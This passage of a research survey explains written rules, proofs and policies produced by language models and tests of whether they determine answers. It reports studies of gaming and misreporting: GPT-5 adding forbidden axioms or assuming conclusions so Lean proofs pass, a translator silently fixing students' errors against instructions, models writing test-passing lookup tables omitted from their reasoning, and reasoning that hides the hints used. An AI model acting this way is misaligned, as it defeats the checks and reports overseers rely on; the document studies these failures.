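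Parab and colleagues examined each step separately. At least one of the 64 English rules was correct in 46.4% of trials, but only 34.5% of trials still had a correct rule after the condensing step. When a correct rule remained, the final program solved the test case 95.9% of the time. When neither step had a correct English rule, the program still succeeded in 37% of those trials. Another language model judged the English rules and may have rejected some good ones, but a program can evidently become correct during revision even if it came from a wrong rule. The program is therefore the place to find the rule that produced an answer.

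A rule that fits every example can still be wrong. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) found that revised rules fit the given examples better, but some did much worse on new examples. One remedy, used in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), is to choose the program with the fewest errors on a validation set. Validation requires more than the two or three examples that many puzzles provide.

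Testing on examples also makes the method less dependent on meaningful names. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) had language models propose logical rules and used Prolog to test them and report what went wrong. With meaningless names in the rules, every model still solved all the tasks but needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many rounds. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the models that lost accuracy without meaningful names had no chance to test their guesses.

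### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

When the rules come from a text, there may be no examples to test them on. The solver or proof checker then confirms only that the conclusion follows from the formal statements. Researchers call a translation "faithful" if it preserves the meaning of the text, regardless of whether the translation produced the answer.

Reordering a few words can change a statement's meaning. One theorem is that certain functions reach a highest value, so there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) contrasts this with "for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high", which is trivially true because x can be the same point as y. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, accepts both as well-formed statements. In a pilot study on graduate-level mathematics, 19%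 of a leading system's translations changed the meaning.

A translation can also hide a mistake in the original, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls "silent correction". *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Feedback from a checker can make a translation less accurate. When a student's error made Lean reject the code as invalid, the system fixed the error while trying to get the code accepted, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

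The same thing can happen with a whole proof. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), ChatGPT-6 (Astra Ultra) turned a wrong proof in English into a correct one in Lean. Checking the Lean proof established that it was valid but gave no evidence that the English proof was.

### Formalization gaming

A language model that has to produce a valid proof could also make its task easier by changing the premises. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that needs no proof. For the problem about the cat, an honest solution and a worthless one might look like this:

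```
axiom T1 : Blue cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x, Blue x → Nice x
axiom R2 : ∀ x, Nice x → HasFriends x
theorem honest : HasFriends cat := R2 cat (R1 cat T1)

axiom h3 : HasFriends cat
theorem worthless : HasFriends cat := h3
```

Lean accepts both proofs. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) studied how often leading models do something like this. They define formalization gaming as a translation error that lets a proof succeed when it would have failed with an accurate translation, whether or not the model was trying to cheat.

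They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has several premises and a conclusion, and the model has to determine whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The researchers ran every condition three times. If the code didn't compile, the model received the error message and could try again, up to a total of three attempts.

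In the one-pass setting, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. In the basic condition, it could choose its answer freely. In a second condition, it had to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another, or report failure. A third condition added pressure with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and omitted the example of reporting failure.

In the two-stage setting, the model first wrote only the axioms and the theorem. It then received these with the original text and had to add a proof without changing the axioms or theorem. The table compares this setting with the basic one-pass condition. The percentages cover only code that compiled.

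| | GPT-5, one pass | GPT-5, two stages | DeepSeek-R1, one pass | DeepSeek-R1, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, correct answers | 85.3% | 69.9% | 86.6% | 76.4% |
| FOLIO, correct when answering "true" or "false" | 93.8% | 70.5% | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Multi-LogiEval, correct answers | 72.2% | 59.1% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| Multi-LogiEval, correct when answering "true" or "false" | 98.2% | 90.9% | 96.7% | 82.8% |

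In one pass, 87% to 99% of the code compiled, depending on the model and condition, and the researchers found no systematic gaming. When told to prove something that didn't follow, the models usually reported failure. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, examined 124 wrong "true" or "false" answers and found that 95 were based on accurate translations.

The pressure may have had some effect, since the judge found inaccurate translations in 17 of 49 wrong answers with the hint, compared with 12 of 75 without it. Kim and colleagues also looked for problems that a model had "proved" both true and false. On FOLIO, most of these had contradictory premises or wrong labels in the dataset, leaving at most four per condition.

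In the two-stage setting, GPT-5 added axioms during the proof in 107 of 909 runs, despite the instruction not to. Two of these runs involved faulty problems, which left 105 to analyse. In 59 of them, GPT-5 assumed the conclusion. In 17, it added common knowledge that the premises didn't state, and in 13, it made something up. In another 12, it added axioms that contradicted the existing ones, and anything follows from a contradiction. The judge considered only two of the 105 cases accurate.

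GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly when it couldn't find a proof. The 105 cases came from 88 problems, and on 73 of these GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others. On those 73 problems, it needed 2.06 attempts on average in runs with added axioms and 1.31 in the other runs. The experiment's design probably contributed to this, because the second stage wasn't allowed to go back and add a necessary premise if the first stage had left it out.

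### Errors that the comparison missed

DeepSeek-R1 changed its axioms in only two runs of the two-stage setting, but it made mistakes in the first stage. One FOLIO problem shows the difference. One of its premises is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a linking rule that a country that wins the most medals at the place where an event is held has won the most at that event.

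GPT-5 translated the premise accurately as a statement about a place but left out the linking rule. In the second stage, it couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain" and wrote that the axiom wasn't legitimate.

DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals in the last Olympics", which is the conclusion itself. It had written in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof then succeeded, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered "true".

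A program can detect GPT-5's addition by comparing the axioms from the two stages, and could enforce the instruction by rejecting any proof that comes with new axioms. Neither measure would catch DeepSeek-R1's error, which was already in the first stage. The translation was consistent and the answer was right, so there was no reason to suspect either. Finding the error requires comparing the axiom with the English sentence, which the judge did without noticing the error.

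The judge missed a similar error in one pass, where a conclusion about "a design by Max" became a statement about a design that Max adores. DeepSeek-R1 answered "true", although its reasoning had reached "uncertain" and the correct answer was "false". When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found six missed errors and some false alarms.

Kim and colleagues found a low rate of gaming in one pass, but their methods may have missed some cases. They looked for wrong answers, problems proved both ways and axioms that changed between stages. An inaccurate translation that leads to the right answer produces none of these signs in one pass. They also examined a sample of correct answers, but with the same judge. They tested only two models under fairly mild pressure, so the results may not apply to stronger models or incentives.

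### Comparing the translation with the sentence

One way to check a translation without a known correct version is to translate it back. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) has a language model turn the logic into English and then back into logic, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, at least one of the steps introduced an error. If they agree, the first translation may still be wrong. For example, if it turned a design by Max into "a design that Max adores", that mistake could survive the round trip unchanged.

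Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, avoid this by using a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. A program derives the possible logical readings of a sentence from the grammar, and Z3 tests whether the language model's translation is equivalent to any of them. "Every student read a book" has two readings:

```
∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))
∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))
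```

In the first, each student may have read a different book, while in the second they all read the same one. FOL-Proof accepts either, so it doesn't determine which reading the writer meant. It rejects a translation only after checking every reading, and gives no verdict if the grammar or the solver can't finish.

When FOL-Proof gave a verdict, it was almost always right on three established sets of logic problems and a new set of deliberately difficult sentences. Language models corrected 4.8% of faulty translations without its feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when given the closest reading the grammar allowed. This kind of check could reject a translation that turned a premise about Tokyo into one about the Olympics, but it couldn't supply the missing linking rule, because no sentence in the problem states it.

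## Decision programs for acting over many steps

A tree that diagnoses a patient or a logic program that solves a puzzle gives one answer per case. An agent that plays a game or controls a robot must choose many actions in a row, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The agent's policy is the procedure that picks each action based on what the agent observes. After each action the environment returns a reward, such as a point for a goal, and a good policy collects as much reward as possible over an episode, which is one game or one attempt at a task.

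Policies are often neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network acts and receives rewards, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The trained network is as hard to read as any other. A written policy is a program with explicit tests, such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up".

Mistakes can do more harm here than in classification. A classifier that gets one patient in a hundred wrong still gets the other 99 right, but a walking robot that makes one bad step may fall and lose all later reward. Even if it stays up, it may end up in a position that its rules don't handle well.

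### Trees copied from a trained network

Early work extracted readable policies from trained networks. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which uses CART to fit a decision tree that imitates a trained network. The tree plays, the network labels each situation the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken, and CART grows a new tree from all the labels so far. VIPER gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm. For the video game Pong, this produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score, while imitation without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

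On a simplified Pong, the tree had only 31 nodes. The solver Z3 found a starting position from which the paddle could miss the ball. After Bastani and colleagues added one node, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

Trees for robot-like bodies are much larger. VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) limited such trees to 1,024 leaves, and the half-cheetah tree earned a reward of 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the network. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of rules by putting a linear formula in each one. All these methods need a trained network to copy.

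### Writing, running and revising

A language model can write a policy as a program, run it, read what went wrong and revise it. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Python programs to play six Atari games. The model received the positions, sizes and velocities of the objects on the screen and a list of possible actions, but no description of how the game works. After each game, it received the score and a record of the play, then wrote a new version of the program.

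One of its Pong programs steered the paddle towards the ball's current height and scored −8. The record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The next version aimed at the height the ball would reach five time steps later. In simplified form, with heights measured from the top of the screen:

```
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if paddle.y < target - 4:    move down
elif paddle.y > target + 4:  move up
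else:                        stay
```

This version scored +18, out of a maximum of 21, in the best game of its run, so the figure may include some luck.

The finished program runs without the language model. It chose an action in about 11 microseconds, while a language model that picked every action itself took 1.29 seconds. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the program, so each action follows from the code and the observation. The method doesn't yet work directly from pixels, so another program first had to turn the screen image into a list of objects.

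Revisions often made programs worse. Every version ran without crashing, but 72% of the 360 games scored below the best earlier game in the same run. The system therefore keeps the best program it has found, even though the language model always revises the latest one.

The record of play matters because a score alone doesn't show why a program failed. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, also gave the model images of the program's behaviour. The resulting programs performed about as well as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, at landing a simulated spacecraft and driving a racing car.

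### Reading the environment's source code

A simulator's source code contains the rules for how actions change the situation and earn rewards. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave this code to GPT-6 Astra, which worked through OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The agent read the code, then wrote, tested and revised a policy without human help. It could play up to 1,600 episodes per task but wasn't allowed to train neural networks. Its final program was the version with the best result over 100 episodes. During play, the program received the same observations as the networks it competed with. It could use what the agent had learned from the source code but had no access to hidden information.

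Zhang and colleagues used 16 tasks of this kind: four battles from the strategy game StarCraft, four cooperation tasks, four grid mazes and four physics tasks. They ran the procedure three times. On 15 tasks, the programs did better on average than model-free reinforcement learning, which learns to act without learning to predict the environment. The exception was a battle of eight marines against nine, where the programs won 85% of the time and the trained networks won 95%. Model-based methods, which learn to predict the environment, beat the programs on four tasks, including both tasks with a two-legged walker.

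The programs also needed far less training. The table gives the average number of environment steps each method took to reach a set level of performance, which was 80% success for the maze and the battle.

| Task | Model-free learning | Model-based learning | Written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door, reach the goal) | never | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| StarCraft, 8 units against 9 of mixed types | never | 972,874 (one run of three) | 70,711 |
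| Spacecraft landing in wind | 2,566,667 | 700,000 | 50,630 |
| Two-legged walker | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

On DoorKey, the program needed less than a two-hundredth of the steps that DreamerV3, the model-based method, did. On the walker, it needed only about 16% fewer steps than model-free learning. Counting environment steps also leaves out what Astra learned in pretraining and the cost of the language model, which averaged about $1 per maze and $14 to $26 per task in the other groups.

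Some of the baselines might have caught up with more training. On one StarCraft map, the model-based method reached 80% in only one of three runs, near the end of its budget of about two million steps.

### The same agent without the source code

Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks with an agent that had the task descriptions and could test its programs but couldn't read the simulator's code. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of battles or mazes won and as total reward for the physics tasks.

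| Task | Model-free learning | Program, no source code | Program, with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9 | 94.8 | 79.0 | 85.3 |
| StarCraft, 8 units against 9 of mixed types | 6.3 | 93.0 | 100 |
| DoorKey | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Spacecraft landing in wind | 148 | 281 | 278 |
| Two-legged walker | 209 | 236 | 296 |
| Two-legged walker, rough course | −96 | −28 | −13 |

With access to the environments' code, the programs averaged better on eight tasks, worse on three and the same on five. They therefore kept most of their advantage over model-free learning without it. Knowledge of the environments may still have mattered, because these are public test environments and Astra may have seen their code in pretraining. The programs' scores in both conditions are also slightly optimistic, because the agent used the same scores to choose its final versions.

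Programs written with access to the source code could be more efficient than those written without it, even when both were equally successful. In a maze of four rooms, the source code shows that each internal wall has exactly one opening, so once a program has found that opening, it can treat the rest of the wall as solid without looking at it. Programs written with the code needed an average of 28.4 actions per maze, compared with 34.4 for those written without it.

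The source code made a larger difference when the agent had to work from recordings and couldn't test its programs. In one such task, a robot arm must open a microwave and a cabinet, move a kettle and switch on a light. On the dataset with few complete demonstrations, programs finished all four jobs in 92% of episodes when the agent had the source code and 3% when it didn't.

The recordings contain rewards but don't show which object earned each one. The code gives a target position for every object and how close the object must get for the job to count as done. In one run, the agent used this to find when each object reached its target, cut the recordings at those points, and labelled each piece with the object moved. This kept movements that turned a stove burner, which earned no reward, out of the examples for moving the kettle.

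Reading the code also helps when rewards are rare. When Zhang and colleagues changed the StarCraft battles to reward only the final outcome, the trained networks won no battles on any of the four maps. The written programs still won every battle on three maps, though their win rate with the eight marines fell from 85% to 56%.

### A retreat rule from StarCraft

In the battle of mixed types, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range, face three Stalkers and six Zealots. Each unit runs its own copy of the program using only what it can observe. The main rule for a Stalker is:

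```
danger = distance to the nearest visible enemy Zealot
retreat if danger < 2.8
        or (steps since last attack < 4 and danger < 5.7)
```

Suppose a Stalker attacks at step 20 while an enemy Zealot is 4 units away, and the distance stays the same. At steps 21, 22 and 23, fewer than four steps have passed and the Zealot is closer than 5.7 units, so the Stalker retreats. At step 24 the second condition no longer holds and the Zealot is still farther away than 2.8 units, so the Stalker attacks again if it has a target in range. If the Zealot had come within 2.8 units, the Stalker would have kept retreating. StarCraft players call this alternation "kiting", and it makes use of the time when a weapon can't fire again.

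To choose a direction, the program adds up pushes away from each visible enemy. Each push is inversely proportional to distance, so an enemy 2 units away counts twice as much as one 4 units away. The Stalker then takes whichever of the four moves best fits the total push, with some further adjustments for nearby units.

The Zealots rank enemy Stalkers by distance, health and shields, and attack the one with the lowest total. They don't communicate, but since they all use the same formula, they tend to pick the same target. In an episode that Zhang and colleagues examined, all five attacked one Stalker and then switched together to the next.

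Other parts of the program are harder to justify from reading it. The Zealots walk north for six steps and then east for eight, whatever they observe, unless something blocks them. The program identifies the map from the length of the observation, which is 136 numbers. These details suit one scenario, and a program written for one battle can fail in another.

### Programs that contain fitted models

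Zhang and colleagues also had the agent write policies for 26 standard tasks from recordings alone. The table compares the policies' average scores with those of the best other method in each group. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means the level of a reference expert.

| Group of tasks | Written programs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through a maze | 176.9 | 62.0 |
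| Walking a four-legged body through a maze | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Running and hopping | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Manipulating objects with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

The other methods had no access to the source code. In the kitchen, programs written without the source code averaged only 50.8, slightly below the best of the other methods.

The ball mazes suit explicit rules. The agent fitted a simple model of the ball's motion to the recordings and found that slowing the ball from a speed of 5 to 0.25 took about 20 steps and 0.48 units of distance. It then wrote a controller that brakes before turns and before the goal. The agent used the motion model to design these rules, but the controller doesn't run the model during play.

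Running and hopping require several joints to move together with precise timing, which is difficult to write as a short list of conditions. Here the agent often turned to statistical models. One half-cheetah policy uses kernel regression, which computes an action from recorded examples:

action(s) = a₁ × k(s, s₁) + a₂ × k(s, s₂) + …

Each sᵢ is a recorded situation, and k is large when the current situation s is close to sᵢ and small when it is far away. A fitting program sets the numbers a. With only ten recorded runs, this policy scored 41.0, about the same as the runs it imitated.

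Such a policy is still a program with no neural network, but reading it explains much less. One policy for a hopping robot draws on 48,000 recorded situations and scored 45.8. Another, written for the same task in a separate run, scored 12.5 using 24,000 situations that the agent had selected differently. The agent's choice of which behaviour to imitate is in the script that prepared the examples, so someone who reads only the finished policy won't find the reasons for that choice.

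A policy for a two-legged walker shows why good imitation may not be enough. The agent chose a model that predicted the recorded actions more accurately in situations that had led to high rewards. In the simulator, the walker lasted 186 of a possible 1,000 steps on average and moved backwards in at least 67 of 100 episodes. A likely reason is that its small errors took it into situations that the recordings don't cover well. VIPER deals with this by having the network label the situations its tree reaches, but an agent with only a fixed set of recordings can't get labels for new situations.

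### Tuning the numbers separately

Even when the agent can test its programs, finding good numbers takes many attempts. In the online walker task, Astra detected that the body was moving ahead of its supporting foot and falling, so it lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules. The walker then stayed upright throughout the episode shown. An ordinary search program can make such adjustments without calling a language model each time.

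Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, split the work in this way. A small language model with 7 billion weights writes a program, including its first guesses for the numbers. Another program replaces every number with a placeholder:

```
before:  force = 8.0 * sin(angle) - 2.0 * speed
after:   force = params[0] * sin(angle) - params[1] * speed
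```

A search procedure then changes the numbers at random, runs the policy in a simulator, and keeps changes that increase the reward. It does this 100 times for each program. The best programs go into the language model's next prompt as examples to improve on. The whole system is therefore looking for

best policy = max over structures of ( max over numbers of the total reward )

Tuning the numbers separately helps because a program can have the right structure and still fail with the wrong numbers. If the system scored programs using the language model's first guesses, it might discard a good idea. Language models also produce numbers as pieces of text and are poor at choosing precise values, and a small error in a control program can make a robot unstable. Tuning need not slow the search, since it can run on ordinary processors while the language model writes the next programs on graphics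 chips.

With the same amount of time, tuning raised the reward on all five tasks:

| Task | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Half-cheetah | 159.1 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Unitree A1, a model of a real four-legged robot | 33.8 | 152.5 |

The gains were largest for the bodies with the most joints. They might be smaller with a stronger language model that makes better first guesses.

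The resulting programs have fewer than 35 lines. The pendulum program pushes in the direction of motion until the pendulum is within about 28 degrees of upright, then switches to a formula that balances it. Tuning can leave misleading code behind. The ball-and-cup program tests whether the distance between the ball and the cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the test always succeeds and the "if" has no effect.

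Ahmed and colleagues also split the work between a language model and a search procedure for simulated bodies. For the half-cheetah, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 14 quantities that might be useful, such as forward speed and the angles of the back legs. A search procedure then found how strongly each should affect each of the six motors. The policy scored 3,959, close to the 4,014 of VIPER's 9,757-node tree, although the two versions of the task may differ. Each quantity is easy to understand, but each motor's command combines all 14, so the policy has 84 fitted weights.

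The search improves whatever the reward measures. On a task with a humanoid body, the policy earned a reward of 473, mostly for staying upright, and typically ended 0.44 metres behind its starting point.

Keeping a program's numbers separate from its rules also makes it easier to adapt. Ahmed and colleagues had Haiku write programs for Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, and then changed the game in eight ways. Under four of the changes, including stronger gravity and narrower gaps, all three programs survived to the time limit unchanged. In three of the five cases where a program failed, a search for better numbers restored full survival without calling the language model again. When gravity pulled upwards, new numbers weren't enough because the program needed different rules.

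## Does the written structure determine the answer?

A written structure determines the answer when a fixed program executes it, as a Python interpreter does with a program that plays Pong. Unless the interpreter has a bug, the answer to every input follows from the structure and the values of its conditions. This guarantee doesn't cover how the structure or the values were produced. The Deep Concept Reasoner can still determine the answer through its choice of rule, and a solver can reason correctly from premises that a language model chose in order to get a particular answer.

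A language model can be told to follow the written structure, but it usually sees the whole case too, so it may base its answer on details outside the structure. Only measurement can show how often it follows the structure, and a good record on past cases doesn't guarantee that it will do so on the next one.

A language model can also write a rule or decision tree but reach its answer some other way. The structure may be sensible and the answer correct, but changing the structure would not change the answer. Readers often can't tell from the text whether the model followed the structure, so they need a test.

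### Changing one condition

An intervention test changes one part of the structure, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answer changes in the way the new structure requires. Suppose a bank gives a language model the rule "approve a loan if the applicant earns at least $40,000 a year and has debts of at most 30% of income; otherwise refuse it". An applicant earns $46,000 and has debts of 20% of income. The model approves the loan, as the rule requires, but it might have done so anyway because the applicant seems reliable. The bank can find out by rerunning the case with altered rules:

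| Rule given to the model | Answer under the rule | Answer from a model that ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | approve | approve |
| Minimum income raised to $50,000 | refuse | approve |
| Debt limit lowered to 15% | refuse | approve |
| Debt limit lowered to 25% | approve | approve |

The change to 25% tests for a different mistake. A model that becomes more cautious whenever a limit gets stricter would refuse the loan, even though debts of 20% are still within the limit. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the bank would have to run each version several times. It would also have to test many applicants, including some the original rule turns down.

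These changes test whether the model uses the rule, but not whether it also uses something else. To test that, the bank keeps the rule, the income and the debts fixed and changes details that the rule doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name or neighbourhood. The answer should stay the same. A model could respond correctly to every change in the table and still favour certain neighbourhoods when an income is close to the limit.

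If the model writes its rule after its answer, editing the rule cannot change that answer. The bank can still change the applicant's income to $38,000 and ask again. If the model now rejects the applicant, the rule has predicted its behaviour, but this shows only that the two match, which is what fidelity measures.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, state similar requirements formally for chain-of-thought reasoning. With P for the prompt, C for the written reasoning and A for the answer, they ask for three properties:

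```
sufficiency:    H(A | C) is low
completeness:   I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
necessity:      changing C changes A
```

H(A | C) is how uncertain the answer remains for someone who knows the reasoning. I(P; A | C) is how much more that person would learn about the answer from seeing the prompt. In the loan example, changing the thresholds tests necessity, and changing the name or neighbourhood tests completeness. None of the properties implies the others, and nobody can establish necessity just by reading transcripts.

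### Why agreement is weaker evidence

A common check on written reasoning is whether the steps are correct and lead to the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied what this check can miss. They trained small transformers on two million arithmetic chains such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, like hours on a clock, so −1 becomes 96. Given the problem, the network writes the middle step and then the answer. It could compute the answer from the middle step, which takes one operation, or directly from the problem, which takes two. Both methods give the same answers when every chain is correct, so we can't tell from correct chains which method the network uses.

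The researchers replaced the first number in the middle step with a random one. If 18 becomes 30, a network that uses the middle step should answer 30 − 19 = 11, while one that skips it still answers 96.

Networks trained only on correct chains used the middle step, although nothing in the data forced them to. Other networks were trained on chains with some random numbers in the problems and middle steps, but with correct final answers. When the middle steps contained few errors, these networks still used them. Above a certain error rate, they increasingly ignored the middle step and worked from the problem, often producing a right answer after a wrong step.

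Wang and colleagues think that training favours the simpler of two methods when both are about equally accurate. In line with this, networks skipped the written step less often when the problem had an extra operation, which made it harder to solve directly.

These networks had three layers and did only arithmetic, so we can infer little about language models from the exact threshold. But a similar effect is plausible in language models. For example, training a model on loan files that pair careless rules with good decisions could teach it to ignore the rules.

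### Deleting a step is a poor test

Some tests delete a step from a chain of thought and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. To evaluate these tests, researchers need examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. For *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains from four language models. The experts couldn't observe the models' internal computations, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and selective explanations. They judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers.

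Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, count unfaithful reasoning for only 107 of the 789 correct answers in the data that Shen's team released. They also found that some labels were mixed up in the documentation, which Shen's team later corrected. The share of correct answers with unfaithful reasoning is therefore about 14% or 23%, depending on the count.

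Angdembay and colleagues found that, among correct answers, deleting steps changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.230 when the reasoning was faithful and 0.405 when the experts considered it an after-the-fact justification. The test assumes the reverse, that deletions matter most when the reasoning is faithful. Over all answers, it had a ROC AUC of 0.349, worse than random guessing. A likely reason is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again.

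Replacing a threshold avoids this difficulty because a model can't reconstruct a $50,000 minimum income that the bank has just made up, as it could a missing line of arithmetic. The new value should still be plausible, because a model might take a $5 million minimum for a typo and go back to a more usual figure.

### Shortcuts missing from the reasoning

Language models can use information that their reasoning doesn't mention. Jia and colleagues collected science questions on which adding a hint changed a model's answer, then had four other language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They judged that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

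In another experiment, they trained Gemma 3 models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing a few tests that appeared in the prompt. The models learned to pass nearly all of the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones, because they increasingly wrote lookup tables. Suppose the program should square a number and the visible tests use 3, 5 and 8. A lookup table could look like this:

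```python
def solve(n):
    return {3: 9, 5: 25, 8: 64}[n]
```

It passes all three tests and fails on every other number. After standard reinforcement learning, the models often submitted such programs, but the reasoning before them almost never contained the table.

Anyone who read the submitted code could still find it there. In this case the code was a better guide to what the model had done than the model's own explanation, because an interpreter runs the code to produce the outputs, while the model's reasoning didn't have to match the code.

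Jia and colleagues then changed the training method. In the version with the most stable results, only computations at the positions of the reasoning text could directly change the weights. The models still used lookup tables, but their reasoning showed the tables far more often.

A model can mention a shortcut in its reasoning without using that reasoning to reach its answer, so the researchers also ran an intervention test, this time on arithmetic problems. Each prompt contained the hint "a Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers altered the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. Over the course of standard training, altering the prompt came to affect the answer more than altering the reasoning did. With most of the modified training methods, altering the reasoning had about as much effect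 or more.

### Safe drafts and risky answers

Even when the reasoning contains a good solution, the answer may differ from it. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with computer code in *BEAVER*. Their method, also called BEAVER, calculates limits on how likely a model is to give an unsafe answer, which is more reliable than sampling a few answers and checking them.

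A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER explores the most probable continuations first, and a program checks each complete answer. Suppose BEAVER has found safe answers with a total probability of 60% and unsafe ones with a total of 25%. The remaining 15% is unchecked, so the chance of a safe answer lies between 60% and 75%. BEAVER certifies a case as risky when the upper limit is below 90%, meaning the model has more than a 10% chance of giving an unsafe answer.

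Wadhwa and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of 10 prompts and selected the chains in which the model had drafted safe code. BEAVER certified the answer as risky after 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for the other. On a separate task about toxic text, BEAVER certified the answer as risky after only 5.8% and 3.0% of the chains in which the model had decided to refuse.

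The code figures of 22% and 49% are shares of cases counted as risky, not shares of unsafe answers, since a model could give a safe answer 85% of the time and still count as risky. They also come from only ten prompts, and "safe" means that a detector found none of the insecure patterns on its list. But BEAVER counts undecided cases as not risky, so the true shares may be higher. Someone who read a safe draft and approved it would have missed these risks. Using a program instead of a language model to copy the draft into the answer would have prevented the departures from it.

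### A language model as the executor

A language model can apply rules whose conditions no ordinary program can check. Wang (2026), in *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, tried this on customer service conversations about refunds and returns. The model Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro scored 60 training conversations on ten named dimensions, such as how complete the customer's identity check was. It scored the recorded replies on ten others, such as how much attention they gave to verifying identity and orders.

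A statistical model learned which kinds of reply go with which kinds of conversation. A decision tree of depth three then approximated that model, and each of the tree's seven paths became a rule in ordinary language. A simplified rule might be "if the identity check is incomplete, ask for the missing information".

To write a new reply, the language model receives the conversation and all seven rules. It has to work out which rules' conditions hold and follow those rules, without computing any scores. Wang counted a reply as successful if it took the right next step, followed the applicable policy and made no unsupported claims. The replies succeeded in 29 of 30 conversations, compared with 28 for a basic prompt.

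The difference is one conversation, and the language model that wrote the replies also judged them. Since the basic prompt succeeded 28 times, a model could score almost as well without using the rules. Earlier wordings of the rules did worse than the basic prompt, which suggests that rules can affect the replies, sometimes for the worse.

Editing a rule and checking the replies would be more informative than the success rate. Suppose the rule for incomplete identity checks were edited to ask for the order number first. If the written rules determine the replies, the model should then ask customers with incomplete checks for their order number first, and its other replies should stay the same.

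Turning a tree into ordinary language also makes the rules less exact. The tree can test whether a score is above or below a certain number, but a word such as "incomplete" has no fixed boundary. If a customer has given a name but no account number, whether the rule applies depends on how the model interprets the word. Two models following the same rule could therefore treat the same customer differently.

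### Judgement inside a condition

If a fixed program executes a rule, something still has to supply the values of its conditions. "Income is at least $40,000" needs only a number from a form. "The patient is frail" needs a judgement. Suppose a hospital uses the rule "if the patient is frail, don't operate". A language model reads the medical record and scores frailty from 0 to 4, and a program treats a score of at least 3 as frail:

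```
if frailty_score >= 3:  do not operate
else:                   operate
```

The rule determines the decision once the score is given. If the hospital raises the threshold to 4, patients with a score of 3 switch from "do not operate" to "operate", so the rule passes the intervention test. But the model that produces the score receives the whole record as input. If the record suggests that a tumour is too hard to reach, the model can output a frailty score of 3 instead of 2, which rules out surgery under the original threshold. Anyone who reads the rule and the score will then wrongly believe that the hospital decided against surgery because the patient was frail.

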